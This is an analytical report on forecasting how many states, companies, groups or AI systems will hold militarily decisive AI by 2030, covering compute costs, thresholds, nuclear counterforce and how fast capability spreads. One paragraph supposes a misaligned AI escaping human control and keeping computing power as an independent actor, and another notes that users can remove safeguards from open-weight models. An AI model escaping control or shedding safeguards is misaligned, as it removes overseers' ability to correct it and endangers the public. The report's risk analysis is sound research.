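# Forecasts of how many actors will hold militarily decisive AI capability

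## What the count is and what it depends on

Forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) and war try to estimate how many parties will be able to use AI to destroy or defeat others at some future date. They mostly consider governments, but also companies, armed groups and AI systems outside human control. A capable actor is a party that can decide for itself to use AI capability above a chosen threshold, and can carry out that decision. The count is the number of capable actors at a stated date.

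Two or three governments might hold decisive AI and impose an order on everyone else, or hundreds of states, companies and armed groups might hold it. Experts are divided. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran between April and June 2026, which drew 362 responses. Respondents moved a slider between two descriptions of 2035, from two or three actors able to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) to dozens able to build it independently. Some 46 percent leaned towards the few and 54 percent towards the dozens. Only 10 percent placed themselves near the middle, so the split reflects disagreement rather than indecision.

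The small majority that expected wide spread partly reflects who answered. The council recruited from its own members and those of partner institutes, and 84 percent of respondents were in North America. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older, and only about a third of that group expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49. A majority of a younger panel would probably have expected concentration.

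Forecasts split because no one knows how much computing AI needs before it changes the military balance. According to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, only the United States and perhaps China could reach that level if it takes far more computing than anyone has yet invested in. If it takes very little, small groups might develop destabilising military capabilities.

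Fast AI progress could concentrate militarily decisive capability in one country or spread it to more actors, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains an argument for each outcome. Suppose one country follows the same path as another, a year behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. If the doublings come faster and faster, the same one-year gap becomes a factor of four, then eight, and a small early lead can become dominance. The paper also raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch.

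Estimates of war and catastrophe differ so much between a world with few holders and one with many because the dangers differ in kind as well as in number. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that with few holders, one state could gain a "strategic monopoly" that puts its rivals at its mercy, and that leaders who see this coming could take preventive action. With many holders, the worry is that one of them will use the capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each additional party capable of frontier development makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. If each holder had the same small chance of starting a catastrophe each year, 300 holders would pose roughly a hundred times the risk of three.

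### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model on huge numbers of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights in response to the model's errors on each batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

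Inference is the running of a trained model, for instance to answer a question or plan an operation. Both training and inference use compute, the processing power that chips supply. A developer needs compute to train a model only once, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights needs none for training, because the weights are a file. But everyone who uses the model needs compute for inference each time they run it. Inference now takes more compute than it used to because recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

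A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor, limit or refuse them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall such a model after release, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and they can run it where no one is monitoring. A developer can also cheaply reproduce part of a stronger model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, even when the stronger model is closed.

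The companies that build the most capable models are known as frontier laboratories. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation in AI. Private firms lead AI development as governments once led nuclear physics and space exploration, which is one reason a forecaster cannot simply count countries.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. It might count as an actor itself if it escaped human control and kept enough computing power to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats such systems as a separate threat alongside rival states and rogue groups.

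### The four links

To become a capable actor, a party has to acquire a capable model, run it at scale, turn its output into military effect, and act without anyone else's permission. Every forecast of the count depends on these four steps, whether or not the forecaster states them.

A party can acquire a model by training, downloading, distilling or stealing one. Most public discussion covers only acquisition, and often only training. The council's survey asked who would be able to build frontier systems, so its results can include states that build a good model but may have no means of fighting with it, and omit states that could never build one but may download or steal it.

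Downloading a model also doesn't give an actor the hardware to run it. The blog post *Open-weights AI models have become good enough* (2026) notes that machines costing around $5,000 can handle models of up to 100 or 200 billion parameters (essentially, weights). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, at least fourteen times as many. A government can buy far better machines than a hobbyist, but it also needs to run many more copies. Running thousands of copies to probe an enemy's networks or work on weapon designs takes a large stock of chips and the electricity to power them. Pruet and colleagues propose that analysts track this capacity directly as "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. They roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI.

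AI output then has to be turned into military force. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes AI as a general-purpose technology that "is not a military capability in itself." For example, several nuclear powers rely on their submarines being hard to detect. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing by a factor of ten. That would be alarming, but a military could use the research to find submarines only after it had built the sensors, put them in the water and trained crews to act on the readings. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

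The last requirement is independence. A country may run its intelligence service on an American company's model and still be unable to use that model in a war the company or Washington opposes. Segal observes that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over something as ordinary as tax. Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, defines sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced systems, a standard that hardly anyone but the United States and China can meet. That standard is sensible for measuring lasting power but too demanding for this count, because a state that has downloaded a model and owns the chips to run it can attack without anyone's permission, even if it could never build the model's successor.

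The chain can be written as a sum. For each candidate party, let *a* be the probability that it acquires a capable model, *r* the probability that it can run the model at scale if it has one, *m* the probability that it can turn the output into military effect if it can do both of those things, and *d* the probability that it can act independently if it has passed every earlier test. Then, adding over all candidates:

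expected count = Σ (*a* × *r* × *m* × *d*)

No probability exceeds one, so dropping any factor can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 parties hold copies of a capable model, 30 percent can run it at scale, 40 percent have forces that could use it, and 50 percent are free of any supplier's veto. If these shares are independent, about six parties meet all three conditions, and a forecast that counted every party with a copy would give 100.

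| What the forecaster checks | Resulting count |
|---|---|
| Possession of a model only | 100 |
| Everything except running at scale | 20 |
| Everything except military effect | 15 |
| Everything except independence | 12 |
| All four links | 6 |

A forecaster who counted downloads would be out by a factor of about seventeen.

Multiplying the shares can also make the count too low, because the states with the most chips tend to have strong armed forces too. Suppose that, of 100 parties, 30 have enough chips and 40 have suitable forces. Multiplying 30 percent by 40 percent suggests that 12 parties pass both tests, but if all 30 with enough chips also have suitable forces, 30 pass. This is why each probability in the sum is conditional on the ones before it. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because the data on chips, armies and suppliers come from different places and rarely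 cover the same list of states.

### The position in December 2026

The leading developers are American. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. GPU cluster performance is a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar".

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. The gap looked smaller when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), published that day, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model as soon as Moonshot published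 the weights, which it promised to do on 4 November. Six weeks after the launch, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

General scores of this kind are weak evidence about weapons. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. He is hardly neutral, since his company competes with the Chinese laboratories, but his estimate concerns the kind of capability that matters for the count.

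As far as public evidence shows, no actor yet holds a decisive military lead from AI. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals together. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely, and treats the capabilities needed for this as speculative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers a more concrete test, which is whether AI undermines a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. No government has shown that it can do this. The same paper predicts that if AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states will keep rough military parity with the leader.

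Armed forces already use frontier models. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude supported American operations in Iran in 2026. But using a model in a war doesn't mean that victory depended on it, and in February 2026 Pruet and colleagues judged that either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or nobody had found the right methods. That judgment is now ten months old, which is a long time in this field, and a secret programme would not appear in the public record. It is fairly certain that no actor has a visible lead, but ruling out a hidden one requires inference.

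### The example question

One question serves as the worked example from here on:

> How many capable actors will there be on 31 December 2030?

The forecast date is 2030, five years before the 2035 horizon in the council's survey, so the survey's percentages can't be applied to it without adjustment. A respondent who expects dozens of frontier developers by 2035 may expect only a handful in 2030.

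The count includes only actors that hold the capability on a single day, so a group that steals a model in 2028 and loses its chips in 2029 is not counted. A government that has the capability but never intends to use it is counted, because the definition depends on what a party can decide and carry out, regardless of its intentions.

A good forecast gives probabilities for a range of numbers, because an average can mislead when opinion is split into two camps. For example, a 46 percent chance of three actors and a 54 percent chance of forty (a stand-in for "dozens") give an average of about 23. A government that planned for 23 would be preparing for an outcome that hardly anyone in either camp expects.

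The count depends on what "militarily decisive" means, which the phrase doesn't specify. If it means a lead over all rivals combined, at most one actor can qualify, whereas any number can qualify if it means the ability to cause a fixed level of harm.

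## Choosing the threshold: a fixed level or a lead over rivals

A forecaster can also set the threshold at closeness to the leader, which a handful of actors usually meet, instead of at a decisive strategic advantage or a fixed level of harm. The right threshold depends on what the forecaster fears. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. Someone studying the nuclear balance needs to measure leads, while a fixed level of harm suits a study of how widely destructive capabilities spread.

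### What each threshold counts

Mateusz, who wrote about AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom meant technology and other strengths great enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". Only one actor can hold such an advantage, so the count is either zero or one, and the expected count equals the probability that some actor gains it. A 5 percent chance gives an expected count of 0.05.

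EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy. An actor that could kill most people on Earth but would die in the retaliation does not meet Bostrom's definition.

A near-leader threshold compares each actor with the leader. A forecaster might count every actor within six months of the leader, or every actor that has trained a model using at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run. The leader always passes, so the count is at least one even if no actor's AI is militarily decisive.

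With a fixed threshold, one actor's success doesn't affect another's. If the threshold is the ability to black out a large country for a month, either three or three hundred actors could meet it.

The research institute Epoch AI uses both kinds of threshold to classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Its *Data on AI Models* sets a fixed threshold for "large-scale" models, which are those trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A "frontier" model is one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so this threshold rises as developers train larger models.

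### How the choice changes a forecast

The two kinds of threshold produce very different counts from the same data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. The forecasters estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from trends in spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. They assumed that the compute of other models would trail the largest run in roughly the pattern seen from 2010 to 2024, which they adjusted for the number of models they expected near the top. They then projected how many notable models would appear each year, drew a compute value for each at random from the adjusted pattern, and counted the models above each threshold.

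The forecast's central scenario has 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 (61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one). But only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute (3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one).

Another 2025 forecast, also built on Epoch AI's data, shows the same contrast. It uses several possible distributions of new models by training compute and counts the models above each threshold. It projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Only 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

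The number of models above a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, can only rise, because a model that passes the threshold stays above it. The number rises quickly because training budgets grow and compute gets cheaper. The number of models near the leader stays low because the largest training run keeps getting larger. Epoch AI assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a record-setting model falls below a tenth of the new record after about 18 months.

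Part of the contrast comes from comparing a running total with an annual figure. Fifteen models a year for four years makes 60 releases that were near the leader when they came out, which is within the 45 to 148 range. The smaller annual figure is the relevant one for a count on a single day, because most of those 60 would have fallen behind by then.

These figures are counts of models, not actors. If ten companies trained all 235 models in Epoch AI's central scenario and kept the weights private, there would be about ten holders. Publishing the weights of just one model could add dozens more, since many governments could then use it. Epoch AI also leaves out unannounced models, which would include any from a secret military programme. Training compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do in a war.

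### How large a lead is decisive

Being much more powerful than an opponent is often not enough to succeed. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three. He distinguishes between being able to impose one's values on other countries without unacceptable moral harm and being able to win a war while taking heavy losses. The lead an actor needs therefore depends partly on how much killing it will accept.

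*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) is an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. In it, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. He concluded that a lead would be decisive only if capabilities changed very fast, especially if the change took most of the world by surprise. His argument applies better to a start-up than to a superpower, because the United States already spends more than $800 billion a year on defence and even a tenfold gain in what that money buys would be enormous.

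The participants also disagreed about 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its stock and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. So even with hindsight it is hard to say whether one actor or none held a decisive capability in 1945.

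### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any lead could be decisive today, since a state facing defeat can threaten to destroy its attacker's cities. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could remove that threat by making possible a counterforce strike, which destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them.

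The argument assumes that the threat of retaliation keeps a leader from dominating other states. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state able to disable every other nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage in return would have a decisive strategic advantage. Weisiger disputes this in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and he doubts that even a reliable monopoly would let its owner win everyday disputes, let alone rule the world.

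The next premise is that counterforce has been too expensive, not physically impossible. An attacker has to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its silos, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, and intercept whatever survives. The attacker's leaders also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale measures the difficulty with a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side relying on interceptors must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends, and it can't keep up.

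Physics may matter more than this suggests. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, noted in an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025 that seawater blocks radar almost completely and that sound, the usual means of detecting submarines, becomes distorted and lost in background noise. Pimpale proposes getting around these limits with satellites that look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, satellites that shine lasers into the water in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow a submarine after it is detected. All three methods have some basis in research, but no one has shown that they could track a whole fleet at once.

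Pimpale then has to show that AI would cut military costs about tenfold, and only for the country in the lead. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, missile defence would become cheaper than attack. The evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. Most of that is office work that AI might do. But even if AI did all of it for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets, including materials, welding and assembly, to fall by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some of those savings, because much of the price of components covers their design and testing.

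The plan's most detailed figures are for space-based missile defence. Pimpale estimates that stopping ten missiles fired in quick succession from one place would take about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, because few would be overhead at the right moment. With cheap reusable rockets and AI-assisted design, launching them would cost about $10 billion and building them another $10 billion.

The same constellation would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion at the current launch price that Pimpale gives and the price per interceptor that the American government estimated in 1988, adjusted for inflation. That is less than half of one year's American defence spending, so if the figures are right, cost alone has not prevented missile defence on this scale. If the 1988 estimate was too low, $20 billion may be much too low as well.

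A further premise is that the defender can't adapt in time. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to be ready to strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states respond. Many responses are cheap, such as building decoy launchers, covering roads with netting or playing recordings of submarines underwater. A defender could also see an attacker filling orbit with interceptors. It might not notice an attacker getting much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, so that kind of lead is more likely to open a brief window of vulnerability.

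Weisiger argues more broadly that war limits even a perfect intelligence. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so the best available plan can still fail. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that French and British generals might have seen through in time. A cleverer planner could have found the best gamble but could not have made it safe. Each innovation also provokes a response, as drones in Ukraine led to jamming and netting. This is a good reason to doubt quick victories on the battlefield, but it is weaker against Pimpale, who disputes Weisiger's assumption that nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find.

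The plan also needs a leader confident enough to use it, and no one can test a first strike on a real enemy. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale replies that an attacker might never have to strike, since a rival that believed itself defenceless might give in. But the rival would have good reason to doubt the attacker's capability, since it can't see a test either.

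This last objection is the hardest to answer, because better AI would improve the plan without making it testable. Timing also matters for the example question. Pimpale places the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and considers only the United States and China able to attempt it. Those dates may be too late, since Pimpale assumes AI will complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, and AI agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But even at Pimpale's fastest pace, a state would need a sufficient lead by the end of 2028 to be ready by the end of 2030, so this route is unlikely to produce a decisive strategic advantage by then.

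### When a lead becomes permanent

A lead that isn't decisive at first might grow until it is. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND, models when an early lead in AGI widens by itself and when rivals catch up. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware available to run it.

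When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations govern the outcome. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use:

d*x*/d*t* = *px* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *qz*

The number *p* is negative if the follower tends to catch up in quality, by copying for example, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI still faster. The number *q* describes the gap in use in the same way, and is always negative in the model. *β* measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. The gaps close if *p* + *q* is negative and *pq* is greater than *βρ*. For example, if *p* and *q* are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because *βρ* is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, because *βρ* is 0.09, even though the follower is still copying.

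The full model adds hardware, which can limit how widely a bloc uses its AI, and lets richer blocs buy more hardware. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and followed each run for 20 years. Investment responded quickly to new technology in half of the runs and more slowly in the rest.

The gaps closed in only 20 to 24 percent of runs, and that share barely changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme. With fast investment, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower in 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62 percent after a two-year one. About 96 percent of these cases involved AI that sped up its own improvement, and they took roughly ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap.

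These percentages reflect the choice of inputs more than the likely future. Sytsma drew *p* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so in more than three-fifths of the runs the leader's AI was feeding its own improvement from the start. Someone who thinks self-improvement is unlikely should expect far more convergence. Many of the diverging runs were also mild. In runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

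Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, hardware investment and learning prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. If AI does speed up its own progress, followers that wait for proof of a lasting lead will probably be too late to prevent that gap.

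The report does not claim that a richer bloc could coerce its rival. A bloc has to convert its wealth into factory output and armed forces before it can win a war, and most of the extreme gaps in the model appear well after 2030. The report's main lesson for forecasting how many actors will hold decisive capability is that the length of a lead alone is a poor guide to whether it will last.

### Why a fixed threshold also moves

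The level of AI capability needed to cause a given amount of harm changes as the people under attack improve their defences. Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all its abilities. One reason is that governments and companies have already protected critical systems, in some cases by disconnecting them from outside networks.

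Suppose that in 2027 ten actors have AI good enough to black out a large country. By 2030, cheaper training and copying have spread AI of that standard to 80 actors. But the country's power companies have used their own AI to find and repair the weaknesses that the attack relied on, and only 15 actors have the better AI now needed to cause a blackout. A forecaster who still used the 2027 standard would count 80 capable actors instead of 15.

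Defences could also get worse, for instance if a utility connects more equipment to the internet without securing it. A forecaster should therefore specify the harm and the target, and assess capability against the defences expected on the forecast date. This makes forecasting harder, because the result depends on how quickly both attackers and defenders adopt AI. Counting models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP avoids that difficulty, but it measures training compute rather than the ability to cause the specified harm.

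### Two hard cases

A state might be able to cripple other countries' power grids with AI but unable to win a war against any of them. In another hypothetical case, a leading state's AI passes the fixed level of harm, and its closest rival will match it in four months.

| Threshold | State that can cripple grids | Leader with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Not counted | Almost certainly not counted |
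| Within six months of the leader | Depends on how recent its AI is | Counted, and so is the rival |
| Fixed level of harm | Counted if a blackout meets the bar | Counted, with the rival joining within months |

A fixed level is too vague until the forecaster names the harm an actor must be able to cause. A state that can cripple a power grid would count if the threshold is causing a month-long blackout, but not if it is defeating a major power's armed forces. Such a state could still start a catastrophe, so leaving it out of an estimate of conflict risk would be a serious mistake.

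The short-lived leader could not complete Pimpale's two-to-five-year programme in four months. It might do something faster, such as disabling a rival's command networks, but it would be risking everything on an untested attack. The near-leader count is at least two with a six-month window but could be one with a three-month window. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by seven months, so a six-month window would exclude China and a twelve-month window would include it.

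### The example question in two versions

Because a decisive strategic advantage has at most one holder, a separate probability describes it better than a count does. The other two thresholds each need their own version of the example question. The fixed-level version is:

> On 31 December 2030, how many actors will be able to use AI to kill at least a million people in another country, or to cut off most of the electricity in a country of 50 million people for a month, despite the defences in place that day?

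An actor counts only if it could not cause the same harm without AI. Otherwise the count would include states that could already do so with their nuclear weapons, and we would learn little about AI from it. The definition of a capable actor also requires that it be able to act without anyone else's permission.

The near-leader version is:

> On 31 December 2030, how many actors will be able to use AI at least as good at military tasks as the best AI any actor had on 30 June 2030?

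This wording turns "within six months of the leader" into a comparison between two dates and keeps the same independence requirement. A government running a year-old open-weight model on its own chips would probably fail this version but could still pass the fixed-level one.

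## Estimating who can afford to train a capable model

An organisation can pass the fixed-level threshold by training its own model, if it can afford one that is good enough. The cost of training such a model falls every year after someone builds the first. The number of organisations that could afford one by the end of 2030 therefore depends on when the first appears, how fast the cost then falls and how much money other organisations have.

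### Why capability spreads while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and those operations produce a model with a certain performance. If *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ the conversion from money to operations and *f*ₐ the conversion from operations to performance, then:

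performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same computation. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys higher performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 many more people could afford to train one, but anyone with $1,000 could train a better one.

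Leaders therefore keep their advantage as capability spreads, unless performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has barely improved them since. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to reach other actors later. The access effect raises the number of actors that reach a fixed level of capability, and the performance effect helps keep the number close to the leader small.

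### The cost of a fixed capability

Suppose the first model to reach some level of capability costs *C*₀, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

For a model that cost $1 billion, the choice of *g* makes an enormous difference after only three years.

| Annual fall in cost (*g*) | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $37 million |
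| 10 times | $1 million |
| 60 times | Under $5,000 |

Many governments could find $37 million, and a keen hobbyist could find $5,000.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) takes the range of 3 to 60 from three earlier estimates. The range measures the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability and doesn't account for falling chip prices. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If that continues, the three costs in the table fall to about $11 million, $300,000 and $1,400. None of these figures includes wages, data or failed experiments.

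### How fast the compute requirement falls

The bottom of Barnett's range comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts, they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. They covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out the later training behind much of the recent progress in reasoning, so a threefold yearly fall is probably too low an estimate for current models.

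The figure of 60 comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). For each of several scores on a general test index, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new low for the training compute used to reach that score, and fitted a line through them. The lines implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 per year, depending on the score. A weighted average was 57, which Scher rounded to 60, but the median was 16. Scher's overall estimate was 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

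A critic pointed out in the comments that the average depends heavily on a few steep lines. The critic added that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. The two still made similar forecasts of how far the compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model would fall in a year. Scher predicted a factor of 20 and the critic about 13.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives intermediate estimates. Its main method finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. A more direct comparison of models gives about tenfold, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400. The evidence for the main method is thin because it estimates how compute affects capability from only 12 models, all from one company. The method excludes models distilled from stronger ones, which is useful here because distillation is a separate route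 to capability.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys all these estimates and puts the rate at about 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×. The best-supported values are about 3× to 10× for a developer without a stronger model to copy, and about 10× to 20× for one that can learn from a stronger model's outputs. A rate of 60× is possible but depends on one sensitive calculation.

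### From cost to a number of organisations

There is little public data on how much each government and company could spend on a model, so a forecaster has to assume a distribution. Suppose that ten organisations could spend $1 billion, and that the number roughly triples each time the price falls tenfold. (Strictly, it rises by the square root of ten.) The number able to afford the model after *t* years is then:

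*N*(*t*) = 10 × *g*^(*t*/2)

After three years, this gives 52 organisations if *g* is 3, about 320 if it is 10, and more than 4,600 if it is 60.

The assumed distribution matters just as much. If the number of organisations that can afford training rises tenfold with each tenfold fall in price, the estimates are 270, 10,000 and more than two million. If it only doubles, they are about 27, 80 and 400. The forecast isn't much use when inputs that look defensible can give results from about 27 to more than two million.

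The calculation is far more stable when it includes costs that don't fall with the price of the final training run. A team of 50 researchers paid $200,000 each costs $10 million a year. The results below include that amount plus an assumed $20 million for data and experiments, and again use the square-root distribution.

| Annual fall in cost | Organisations that can afford the training run | Organisations that can also afford $30 million in other costs |
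|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 52 | 39 |
| 10 times | 316 | 57 |
| 60 times | 4,648 | 58 |

On these assumptions, the dispute over whether *g* is 10 or 60 hardly matters, because by then the training run costs so little that nearly all the money goes on people, data and experiments. If AI systems could do most of the research and cut the other costs to $3 million, the last column would rise to about 160 for *g* = 10 and 180 for *g* = 60.

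Thirty million dollars may be too little to train a capable model, because developers must pay for experiments and researchers as well as the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. It estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

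### The case for spread as the default

Falling costs will probably let more organisations afford any given capability unless governments act to prevent it. The leaders' monopoly on a new capability is temporary, because the efficiency gains that let them build more capable models also let others match their earlier ones. Keeping methods secret delays this, but researchers elsewhere often find the same methods or substitutes.

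The history of cryptography supports forecasts that AI capability will spread beyond governments' control. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each of its code-breaking machines, or roughly $1 million in today's money. The American government kept a near-monopoly on strong encryption for decades, partly because hardly anyone else had the computers. Academic researchers published a powerful encryption method in the late 1970s, and by the 1990s ordinary people had computers fast enough to use it, which they did despite export controls.

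The comparison with encryption fits downloading a model better than training one. People who encrypted their email in the 1990s ran an algorithm that someone else had worked out and published, whereas training a model takes a research team as well as a fast computer. The precedent is therefore good evidence that software spreads, but weaker evidence that dozens of organisations will learn to build frontier-level models themselves.

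Past estimates of how fast training costs fall in money terms are also lower than the upper figures for compute. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training to a fixed level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. The image classifier became cheaper at almost the same rate.

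### Rising costs, scarce talent and secret methods

Although the cost of reaching a fixed capability is falling, the cost of staying at the frontier is rising. *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, an organisation that matched the leader's spending today and then kept its budget flat would, after three years, be spending about one forty-third as much as the leader.

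Clever methods don't seem to make up for a large gap in training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, comparing each model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning with its training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models.

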